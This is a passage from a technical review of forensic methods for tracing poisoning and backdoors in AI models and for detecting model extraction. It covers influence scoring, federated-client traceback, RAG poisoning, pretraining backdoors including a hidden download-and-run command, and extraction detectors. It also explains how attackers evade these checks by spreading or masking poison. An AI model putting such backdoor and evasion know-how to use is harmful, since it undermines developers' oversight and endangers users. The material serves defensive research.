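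They did not test a "false flag", in which the attacker crafts an input so that the traceback leads to an innocent data supplier. They advise having a person confirm any accusation, and they say the developer needs reliable records of where each example came from.

### Renormalised influence

Hammoudeh and Lowd went back to scoring individual examples and looked for why the scores were so bad. They started with TracIn, which avoids the Hessian by following the actual training run. Training on an example with gradient g moves the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. This changes the loss on the bad output by about −η(a · g), where a is the gradient of that loss and a · g is the sum of the two gradients' entries multiplied in pairs. If the gradients point in similar directions, the step made the bad output more likely. For each training example, a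 variant called TracInCP computes η(a · g) at every saved checkpoint and adds up the results.

Both TracIn and the influence function give low scores to examples that the model has learned well. By the chain rule, an example's gradient is the product of two factors: how fast the loss changes with the model's raw output, and how fast the raw output changes with the weights. In a two-class model, the size of the first factor is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the example's label. This factor is 0.4 for a difficult example with p = 0.6 and 0.001 for a thoroughly learned one with p = 0.999, so the second example's score is 400 times smaller if everything else is equal.

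Poisoned examples tend to have individual influence scores close to zero. A trigger is a simple pattern, and every planted example teaches the model the same thing about it, so the model soon fits them all almost perfectly. If there are 500 planted examples, the other 499 make any single one nearly redundant.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested existing methods for tracing outputs to training examples on a deliberately easy problem. They trained networks to distinguish frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and added 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled "aeroplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros roughly at random, while networks trained with them always classified new zeros as aeroplanes, so the added zeros were clearly responsible. But across 30 trained networks, none of the methods consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential examples for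 a new zero, and influence functions ranked pictures of frogs highest.

Their remedy, renormalisation, is to divide each gradient by its own length, so that only its direction counts. Applied to TracInCP, this gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS. With b for the number of examples in each training batch, the score is

GAS = Σ (η/b) · (a · g) / (‖a‖ ‖g‖)

where the sum runs over the saved checkpoints and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

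Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient for the bad output is (1, 0). A poisoned example has the gradient (0.01, 0), which points in the same direction but is very short. A clean example has the gradient (0.5, 5), which is long and points mostly in a different direction. Without renormalisation, their scores are 0.01 and 0.5, so the clean example looks fifty times as influential. With renormalisation, the scores are 1 and about 0.1.

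In the frog experiment, the renormalised methods consistently ranked zeros in all of the top five places. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds, rose by up to 25 times. GAS did best overall.

A renormalised score can rank examples, but it no longer estimates how much the loss would have changed. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore checked the rankings by deleting the examples that each method ranked highest for a particular test picture, retraining 20 models, and counting how many misclassified the picture. They used five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with no poison in them. Renormalised rankings did at least as well as the originals at every deletion size. This is good evidence that they find groups of examples that matter together, although the networks were small and were trained on only two classes each.

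A careful attacker's poison could go unnoticed if it worked through the middle layers, because other layers can dominate the gradient. In one network, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length. A version called GAS-L addresses this by renormalising each layer separately. Using checkpoints from training also helps, because an attacker can craft examples that look harmless to the finished model, but they can't work unless their gradients lined up with the target's at some point during training.

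GAS can also be used without a known bad output. Hammoudeh and Lowd built it into a system called FIT, which searches a batch of inputs the developer is worried about for any with an unusual number of highly influential training examples. They report that in attacks against image, speech and text models, GAS often found all the malicious examples without flagging any clean ones.

### When the poison came from a participant

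In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train one model without handing over their data. A server sends each client the current model. The client trains it on its own examples and returns only the change in the weights. The server combines these updates, usually by averaging them, and starts another round. The server has no training examples to search, so an investigator looks for malicious clients instead.

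FLForensics, which Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, works from stored updates. Every ten rounds or so, the server saves the shared model and the update from each client. After a bad output, the software estimates how far each client's saved updates lowered the loss on it:

s = −Σ α (a · u)

Here u is the client's update at a checkpoint, α is the server's learning rate, and a is again the gradient of the loss on the bad output, so the calculation doesn't need the training examples.

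Relying on this score alone can flag honest clients as malicious. Suppose the backdoor makes the model label any picture with the trigger "bird". An honest client whose photographs are nearly all of birds also pushes the model towards answering "bird" for everything, including pictures with the trigger. Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score from a control input, such as random noise labelled "bird". The honest client scores high on both inputs, while a malicious client scores high on the picture with the trigger but low on the noise.

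The software clusters the clients by their two scores and keeps the clusters whose average first score is positive. It then flags the kept clusters whose ratio of second score to first is no higher than the ratio for all the kept clusters pooled. The pooled ratio is in effect an average, so at least one cluster always falls at or below it, and the method flags some clients even if poisoning didn't cause the mistake. Jia and colleagues therefore added a check that compares the two scores before the software flags anyone. The check correctly classified 48 of 50 mistakes caused by the attack and 49 of 50 that were not.

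In tests on five datasets and three attacks, FLForensics classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations and at least 95% of clients in the other four. Most tests used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Removing the control input made FLForensics less accurate, and it wrongly flagged 10 of the 80 honest clients as malicious in the standard CIFAR-10 test.

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker can evade FLForensics only by accepting a weak attack. Their results mostly support this. But when each malicious client attacked in a random fifth of the rounds, FLForensics missed 35% of the malicious clients and the backdoor still worked 20% of the time, which may be enough for someone trying to get malware past a scanner.

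Storage is a practical limit. Keeping 150 checkpoints for 100 clients took about 15 gigabytes for a very small image classifier, and storage grows in proportion to model size. For a model with a billion weights, at four bytes each, the same schedule would need about 60 terabytes. With only 10 checkpoints, the software still identified every malicious client on CIFAR-10 but also wrongly flagged three honest ones. Saved updates can also reveal something about clients' private data to anyone who later breaks into the server.

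#### Training on data that nobody can see

Some hospitals and banks use a stricter arrangement called secure multi-party computation, in which each data owner splits its examples into scrambled shares and sends them to several servers. The servers train a model together without any of them having access to the original data. In this setting, traceback should identify a data owner without exposing individual examples, since even a list of example scores could reveal whose records were in the training set.

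An earlier system, Camel, unlearns each owner's entire dataset in turn and checks whether the mistake disappears. This works when one owner supplied all the poison. But Rose and colleagues show that if the attacker duplicates the poison in just two owners' datasets, even perfect unlearning can fail completely. As in the masking example, but with 2 culprits instead of 500, removing either owner's data leaves the other's copy, so the mistake remains and both owners look innocent.

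Rose and colleagues' own system, UTrace, compares the gradient of the bad output with that of each training example, as GAS does, and combines the results into one score per owner. A duplicate in another dataset doesn't change the direction of an example's gradient, so it can't hide the example in the same way. However, averaging the results can hide a small number of poisoned examples. If an owner has 10,000 examples, of which 50 are poisoned with a similarity of 0.9 and the rest have a similarity of zero, the average is only 0.0045. UTrace therefore uses only the most relevant examples in each dataset. Rose and colleagues tested it with ten attacks on four datasets and report that it works at low poisoning rates and when the poison is spread across several owners' datasets.

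Owners may have deleted their data by the time someone notices a problem, so UTrace saves gradients during training. It keeps only the final layer's gradients and compresses them with random projections, which shorten long lists of numbers while roughly preserving the similarities between them.

### Unbalanced training data

Most of the classifiers in the Poison Forensics experiments were trained on datasets with similar numbers of examples in each class. Jia and colleagues instead drew about 20,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 so that some classes were much larger than others. They added a trigger to 10% of the pictures and labeled these as one of the larger classes. All the data was in one place, as it would be for an ordinary developer, so they adapted FLForensics by treating each example as a client.

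Poison Forensics found all the poisoned examples but also flagged 18.9% of the clean ones. A method that combined GAS scores with Jia and colleagues' clustering flagged 19.1% of the clean examples. With one example in ten poisoned, both methods would have a precision of about 37%, so nearly two in three flagged examples would be clean. FLForensics flagged 0.8% of the clean examples and missed 0.5% of the poisoned ones, for a precision of about 93% at the same poisoning rate.

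The reason is probably the same as for the birdwatcher. Clean examples from a large class also push the model towards that class's label, and without a control input their effect looks like that of the attacker's examples. This was a single experiment by the developers of the winning method, and the GAS version did not use Hammoudeh and Lowd's own procedure for deciding which examples to flag. Still, the drop in precision is very large, and data collected from the web or from customers is seldom balanced, so an investigator should be reluctant to name a supplier based on either older method if the wrong label belongs to a common class.

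### When the poison is in a retrieval database

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a database for passages related to the user's question and adds the best matches to the prompt. An attacker who can edit a page in that database can change the answers without touching the training data. The edit doesn't change the model's weights, so influence functions and unlearning can't trace a bad answer to the edited page.

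Counterfactual testing is far easier in this setting. To see whether a passage caused a wrong answer, the investigator deletes it from the prompt and asks the question again, which takes seconds. If the system logged the passages it retrieved, there may be only five or ten to test. The investigator needs the database as it stood when the system gave the answer, because the attacker may have since changed the page back.

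Masking can still occur. If the attacker planted 40 passages on the same subject and the system retrieves five at a time, deleting the first five brings up the next five, and the answer doesn't change. The search has to continue until the planted passages run out. RAGForensics, a traceback system that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, works in such rounds, retrieving a batch of passages and prompting a language model to classify each as poisoned or not. The language model could flag a passage that is merely surprising or badly written, so it is safer to add a counterfactual test by deleting the flagged passages as a group and checking that the answer changes.

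### What the investigator has to have

| Method | Starting point | Data needed | Records needed from training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Known bad output | Whole training set | Final weights | Score for each example |
| Poison Forensics | Known bad output | Whole training set | Final weights and training code | Set of poisoned examples |
| GAS | Known bad output, or a batch of inputs to screen | Whole training set | Checkpoints and learning rates | Score for each example |
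| FLForensics | Known bad output and a control input | None | Checkpoints with every client's update | List of malicious clients |
| UTrace | Known bad output | None, if the gradients were saved | Compressed gradients from checkpoints | Score for each data owner |
| RAGForensics | Question and wrong answer | Retrieval database | None | List of poisoned passages |

A developer that keeps only the final weights and the training set can use the first two methods but not GAS, which also needs checkpoints saved during training. The developer has to decide to save them before training starts, when nobody has a particular attack in mind. Someone with only API access can't use any of these methods, because they all need gradients or updates from inside the model.

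The gradient formulas carry over to language models without much change. The bad output is a piece of text instead of a label, and its loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens. The difficulty is the amount of computation. Poison Forensics needs a gradient for every training example, and its unlearning step fine-tunes the model on the rest of the training set as well as on the suspect cluster. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, one round could take as much computation as another pass through the corpus, and existing influence estimates for large language models rely on heavy approximation. The methods are much more practical if the investigator has reason to think the poison entered during fine-tuning. A fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples is no larger than CIFAR-10, although the model may be thousands of times bigger than those in these experiments.

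## Searching a training corpus of billions of documents

Until 2025, researchers studying poisoning during pretraining (the long first stage of training, on scraped text) generally assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%, or a million documents in a corpus of a billion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough, however much clean text the corpus contains. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work.

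### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

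Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 means the text is visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents did not work reliably on any of them. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%.

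The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in a second attack, which made a model switch from English to German, and in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs, although models never learned its backdoor, a hidden command that leaks the user's credentials, from fewer than 750 examples.

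The figure of 250 documents may not hold for other behaviours or larger models. Writing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, and nobody has repeated the experiment on models much larger than 13 billion weights. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make a model write vulnerable code or ignore its safety training. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

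Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour and included the later training. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor made the model download and run a script from the attacker's web address. When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one trigger, a file path containing "anthropic", and on 10.5% of prompts with another, a string of rare characters.

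That 0.1% was about 500,000 short documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare-character trigger, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts. A complex behaviour therefore seems to need far more than 250 documents to work reliably, though 1.4% might be enough for an attacker who can reach thousands of users.

The attacker also has to get the documents into the corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments posted on other people's web pages would get in, using simulated comments to avoid harming real sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived developers' junk filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would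 have to try about 190,000 pages. That is feasible with automated posting, but it should leave traces on many sites.

### Why most flagged documents are innocent

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and an investigator's filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The filter catches 225 of the poisoned documents but also flags about 100,000 clean ones, for a precision of 0.2%. At one minute per document, a person would need about 1,670 hours to read all the flagged ones. For even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 4.4 million clean documents.

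The same filter is much better for cleaning a corpus than for accusing anyone. A developer can delete all 100,225 flagged documents and lose only 0.01% of the corpus. That leaves 25 poisoned documents, and in the gibberish experiments even 100 were too few for the attack to work. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant 2,500 documents, of which 250 will get through. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that filters need nearly perfect recall.

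An investigator can do better by looking for what the flagged documents have in common. The 225 poisoned documents may share a rare string, a web domain or a posting date, while the 100,000 clean ones are mostly unrelated to each other. An investigator who starts from a known bad output can also narrow the search to documents related to that output.

### Exact matching

The fastest search looks for text that appears word for word in both a training document and the model's output. Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so infini-gram, a search engine for training corpora, builds a list in advance of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the list, and the software can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. For 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about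 42 steps.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used infini-gram to trace the answers of OLMo, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI publishes together with all the training data. OLMoTrace works as follows:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word anywhere in the training data.
2. It keeps the stretches whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
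3. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that counts the words they share with the prompt and answer and gives more weight to rare words.

The corpus has 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. A search takes about 4.5 seconds on average on a machine with 40 terabytes of disk and no graphics processors.

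OLMoTrace is meant for curious users, and an investigator would have to change its settings. Its limit of ten documents per stretch of text could leave out 240 of 250 poisoned documents, so querying infini-gram directly and retrieving every match is better.

The choice of search text matters even more. In the gibberish attack, every poisoned document contained different random tokens, so a search for the model's gibberish will probably find none of them, but a search for the trigger word finds all 250. In the attack on command-typing models, searching for the trigger would work badly. The backdoor responded to file paths that had never appeared in the poison almost as often as to those that had (92.0% and 92.2% of prompts after the first stage of fine-tuning). A search for the path in the suspicious prompt might therefore find nothing, while a search for "anthropic" would return a huge number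 of harmless pages. The best search text is the attacker's web address, because the backdoor can't work unless the model has learned it.

Small changes to the text also defeat exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token excerpts, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, it fell far behind a competing method because the renamed variables broke the code into short fragments that many documents share.

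*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index of the text's bytes instead of its tokens. The index can be larger than the machine's memory, so more people can afford to search a large corpus, though the search still finds only exact matches.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output. The model may have learned a common phrase from thousands of other documents, or from a paraphrase that the search can't find.

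### Similarity search

BM25 can search a whole corpus without requiring an exact match, since a document scores well if it shares enough rare words with the query. Embedding search can also find a paraphrase that has hardly any words in common with the output. A separate model converts each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the software returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's.

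BM25 and embedding search are both good at finding documents that state a particular claim. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues tested this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), using a model with 8 billion weights and its whole training corpus, C4, which contains 365 million passages of web text. They searched for passages supporting 5,415 facts, such as the country in which a college is located. For each fact, a method scored 1 if the first passage it returned supported the fact, ½ if the first supporting passage came second, and so on. BM25 averaged 0.687, embedding search 0.636, and the researchers' own influence method, TrackStar, 0.338.

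BM25 is a sensible place to start if a chatbot repeats a false claim about a vaccine, but it is less suited to backdoors. To vary their poison, Hu and colleagues had a language model write documents on 10,000 technical topics in 50 styles, including forum answers, manuals and notes on software changes. The rule connecting the trigger to the command may take up one sentence of each document. A search for documents similar to one of these would probably return harmless documents on the same topic before poisoned ones on other topics.

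A more basic problem is that similarity search compares texts without examining the model, so it would return the same documents even if the developer had never trained on them.

### Influence estimates at scale

Influence functions use the model's gradients and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its loss. For a large language model, both the Hessian and the full set of gradients are too big to handle directly.

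The Hessian is the easier of the two to shrink. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 256 trillion entries. EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues applied to language models in 2023, approximates it mainly with two 4,000 by 4,000 tables that have 32 million entries in total. One table is for the layer's inputs and the other is for the gradients at its outputs. But the method does not store the training gradients, so the software has to recalculate them for each new batch of model outputs. Chang and colleagues note that this earlier work searched only a small part of the corpus, for fewer than 100 model outputs.

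TrackStar calculates each passage's gradient once and keeps a compressed copy:

1. It divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's usual size, so that a few large ones don't dominate.
2. It compresses the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
3. It corrects for curvature with an approximate Hessian, which also reduces the weight of whatever all the questions of one type have in common.
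4. It scales every compressed gradient to the same length and scores a passage by the cosine between its gradient and the output's.

The scaling in step 4 is the renormalisation that Hammoudeh and Lowd found very important for small image classifiers, and it was just as important here. On the fact-finding test, a version without curvature correction scored 0.252 with scaling and 0.003 without it.

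#### What it costs to store a gradient for every document

Storing 65,536 numbers per document, at four bytes each, takes about 262 kilobytes. For the 365 million passages of C4, the total is 96 trillion bytes, which matches the 87 terabytes Chang and colleagues report if they count a terabyte as 2⁴⁰ bytes. An index of a billion documents would need 262 terabytes. Adding more numbers per document was still improving results for the 8-billion-weight model, but the researchers stopped at 65,536 for lack of memory.

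*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the gradients further. The gradient for one weight matrix is a table, which earlier methods shrink to, say, 32 rows by 32 columns, or 1,024 numbers. LoRIF approximates this smaller table as one column multiplied by one row, so it stores only 64 numbers. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces the loss of safe behaviour back to training data, uses the same format.

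The table compares the storage needed for a model with 8 billion weights in 224 matrices (the layout of Llama 3.1 8B), at four bytes per number.

| Stored for each document | Size per document | Size for a billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 32 GB | 32 million TB |
| TrackStar gradient, 65,536 numbers | 262 KB | 262 TB |
| LoRIF gradient, 64 numbers per matrix | 57 KB | 57 TB |
| Text embedding, 768 numbers | 3 KB | 3 TB |

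Smaller files also make searches faster, since most of the time is spent reading from disk. In Li and colleagues' test with a small model and 233,000 training examples, an earlier method took 211 seconds to answer 1,000 queries and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. LoRIF took 7 seconds. They also ran LoRIF on a model with 70 billion weights, but searched only 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, about 0.1% of the number of documents in OLMo's corpus.

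Calculating the gradients for the index takes roughly as much computation as training on each document once. Chang and colleagues trained on C4 twice, so indexing it should have taken about half as much computation as training. Once the index exists, each new bad output needs only one new gradient and a pass through the stored ones.

An investigator with a smaller budget can use BM25 or embeddings to select a million candidate documents and calculate gradients only for those. Storing the gradients in TrackStar's format would take about 262 gigabytes. But the first search may discard the documents that influenced the model.

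#### Whether high-scoring documents cause the behaviour

Retraining without the high-scoring documents takes too much compute at this scale, so Chang and colleagues used a less demanding test. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single high-scoring passage and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. Averaged over the ten highest-ranked passages for each fact, the rise was 2.11% for TrackStar, 0.83% for BM25 and 0.54% for embedding search. When they repeated the comparison on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 0.90%, more than the 0.52% rise from sentences known to state the fact.

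TrackStar therefore finds text that affects the model, even when a person would not see the connection. But training a finished model on a passage differs from leaving that passage out of the original training, and if 250 poisoned documents all teach the same thing, training on one more of them may change very little. Some of TrackStar's choices also look like noise, such as the advertisement for a comedy podcast that it ranked first for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

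A model's wrong answer may not come from a training document that supports it. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 answers that the model got wrong, and for only 28.5% of them did the ten highest-ranked passages include one that supported the answer. Many of those supported answers were defensible, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian". Most of the other 71.5% seem to have been guesses based on partial matches, such as another person with the same first name.

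Researchers can test influence scores on smaller models by retraining them. *STRIDE* (2026) does this for models with up to 1.38 billion weights, trained on 18.2 billion tokens. It compares the effects that each method predicted with the behaviour of models trained on 256 subsets of the training data. The paper reports that its method, also called STRIDE, beat all earlier methods and took 9.9 hours on the largest model, less than a tenth of the time the best earlier method took. However, the correlations in such tests can be very low. RDS, one of the methods compared, scored about 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement.

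Even a method that follows the whole training run can give unstable answers. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia editing affects language models, used MAGIC, which works backwards through every step of a fine-tuning run to estimate the effect of removing each document. A pilot experiment suggested that the scores can shift with the order in which the model saw the documents, and that MAGIC's internal checks don't reveal this. The study therefore repeated the calculation with several orders. An investigator who intends to name a supplier based on influence scores should do the same.

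These tests all concern facts or general behaviour in clean data. Their results are encouraging, but they do not show that influence estimates can pick 250 poisoned documents out of a billion.

### Poison with no visible sign

Some training data changes a model's behaviour without containing anything a reader would recognise as related to the change. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, asked it to continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answered with enthusiasm for cats.

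The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Cloud and colleagues also showed it in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Another group reproduced it in Gemma 3 4B. The effect does not seem to pass between arbitrary models. Cloud and colleagues didn't observe it when the teacher and student had different base models, so a malicious supplier would need to know which model its customer planned to fine-tune.

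The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces compute by training a small number of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the danger is mostly confined to models fine-tuned with LoRA. This explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Neither exact matching nor similarity search can connect a list of numbers in the training data with a model's preference for cats. Influence estimates might, since they compare gradients instead of words, but the effect is presumably spread over thousands of examples that each contribute very little. A record of which model generated the data and what instructions it had is more promising evidence.

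A trigger can also be missing from the corpus. Souly and colleagues describe an attack by Bouaziz and colleagues in which the attacker computes training texts that teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt without containing the prompt. An investigator who found the prompt in the API logs and searched the corpus for it would get no matches, and might wrongly conclude that the data was clean.

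### When the corpus has changed since training

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could poison a dataset published as a list of links by buying expired domains on the list. If the attacker has since removed the poison, a hash mismatch will show that the page has changed, but investigators can't recover the missing version from the hash. Ordinary edits also cause mismatches.

Wikipedia has a similar weakness. Developers train on periodic snapshots of it, and Carlini and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can edit an article just before a snapshot. Volunteers may reverse the edit within minutes, but it remains in the snapshot. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's team estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way. The live article may no longer contain the edit, so the investigator has to search the snapshot that the developer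 used.

For other web pages, the nearest equivalent is a dated crawl. Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text in pretraining corpora, publishes each crawl as a separate collection. If the developer used one of these, the investigator can retrieve the page as it was when the crawler visited. If the developer ran its own crawler and deleted the raw pages, there may be no copy.

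Processing also changes the text when developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed most of the signal from gibberish and other unnatural poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The trained model could then repeat a claim whose original wording is nowhere in the processed corpus, and the rewritten version doesn't include an author or website. To trace the claim to its source, an investigator needs both versions of each document and a record that links them.

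### Repairing the model

Once the investigator has found the poison, the developer would like to remove its effect without retraining the model. There is little good evidence that approximate unlearning, which Poison Forensics uses only as a test, can do this. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. An unlearned model that passes a test with the known trigger may also still respond to variants of it, especially if the trigger generalises beyond the examples in the poison, as the "anthropic" file paths do.

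Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Souly and colleagues continued to train their language-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, but they could not explain this dependence from three examples. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the later stages of clean training barely changed the backdoor. Their 4-billion-weight model responded to the file-path trigger on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning on example conversations, 91.3% after training on human preferences, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on terminal tasks.

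Graf and colleagues had more success with a subtler poison, which made models favour one company over a competitor without any trigger. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the bias, especially in larger models. About 40% of the original effect remained at 65 million weights and under 15% at 709 million. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor was stronger in larger models at the end of training. This may be because ordinary fine-tuning data draws on a model's general opinions but never includes the trigger, so it doesn't correct the backdoor.

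The remaining option is to retrain the model without the poison. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per weight per token. The estimates below assume that a graphics processor sustains 400 trillion operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour to rent.

| Model | Training tokens | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 14,000 | $35,000 |
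| 32 billion weights | 4.6 trillion | 610,000 | $1.5 million |
| 520 billion weights | 11 trillion | 24 million | $60 million |

These figures leave out failed runs, staff, and the fine-tuning and safety testing that the developer would have to repeat. The figures for the largest model also depend on tens of thousands of processors being available, since 10,000 would take more than three months.

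A developer can reduce the computation needed for retraining by removing the poison and restarting from a saved checkpoint. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first will probably appear within the first 1% of training, so hardly any checkpoint is completely clean. But a checkpoint from 40% of the way through has been trained on only about 100 of them, and 100 were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor even in a complete training run. Restarting there would save 40% of the computation, although the developer would have to test the result and could not assume that the same threshold holds for other behaviours. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, the developer can keep the pretrained model and redo only the fine-tuning.

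## Telling extraction from ordinary use in API logs

Someone copying a language model can send the same prompt as an ordinary customer, so the text of a prompt isn't always enough to tell them apart. "Solve this equation and show each step" might come from a schoolchild, a tutoring company, or a developer collecting worked solutions to train a rival model.

A long run of prompts is more informative than a single one. Suppose 2% of ordinary prompts are maths problems, compared with 10% of the copier's, and the copier sends one in every 1,000 prompts that the service receives. The chance that any single maths problem came from the copier is only about 0.5%. But 1,000 ordinary prompts would include about 20 maths problems, give or take four or five, while 1,000 of the copier's would include about 100, which ordinary use would almost never produce by chance.

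Even this only shows that the account is atypical. The tutoring company may send only maths problems, and customers like that are the main difficulty for every method described here.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, found that single prompts reveal little about extraction. They scored individual extraction prompts with two existing methods for spotting unusual text. Given one extraction prompt and one ordinary prompt, the better method gave the extraction prompt the higher score 70.1% of the time. The other did so 49.5% of the time, no better than chance.

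### PRADA and image classifiers

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues built an early detector for streams of queries, which they described in *PRADA* (2018) and presented at a conference in 2019. It protected image classifiers from attackers who had only a few real pictures and made more by altering them in small steps. PRADA works on one client at a time:

1. When the client submits a picture, the software measures its distance from the most similar earlier picture that the classifier put in the same class.
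2. Once it has more than 100 of these distances, it discards any that are more than three standard deviations from the average.
3. It computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, W, which is close to 1 if the distances follow a bell curve and lower if they don't.
4. It raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold.

Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between ordinary clients' pictures to do the same. An attacker's altered pictures are each about one step away from an earlier picture, so their distances cluster around a few values.

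On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA with a threshold of 0.96 raised no false alarms and detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, soon after the attackers used up their 100 real images. A third attack took 5,560 queries to detect because it began with 5,000 random images.

Detecting extraction was harder for traffic signs, because the threshold that caught every attack also raised many false alarms on a simulated self-driving car, which photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached. The published false-positive rate of 0.1% for that threshold excludes the car's queries.

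PRADA also depends on the attacker making artificial pictures. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that Mei and colleagues found it insensitive to attacks such as KnockoffNets. Those attacks can use pictures from an unrelated dataset, so the attacker has not controlled the distances between them.

Most extraction from language models resembles KnockoffNets in this respect. The attacker takes prompts from encyclopaedias, textbooks or collections of exercises, with no fixed step between one prompt and the next. A chatbot's answers also don't fall into a small set of classes within which to compare prompts. When Liu and colleagues applied PRADA's original procedure to text, it flagged 51.6% of ordinary streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams, so an alarm was not useful evidence of extraction.

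PRADA has another weakness, which is not limited to text. It examines each client separately, and Diao and colleagues point out that an attacker can evade such detectors by spreading queries over many accounts.

### Comparing a window of traffic with the past

The detector that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026 tests a batch of prompts, called a window. The window can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service.

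1. The developer collects past prompts that it believes are innocent. An embedding model converts each into a list of numbers, as in similarity search.
2. The software converts a window of 1,500 new prompts in the same way.
3. It compares the window with 20 random batches of past prompts, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and averages the results.
4. It flags the window if the average is above a threshold.

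To set the threshold, the software compares 1,000 pairs of benign batches and takes the value that only 5% of the pairs exceed, so it needs no examples of attacks.

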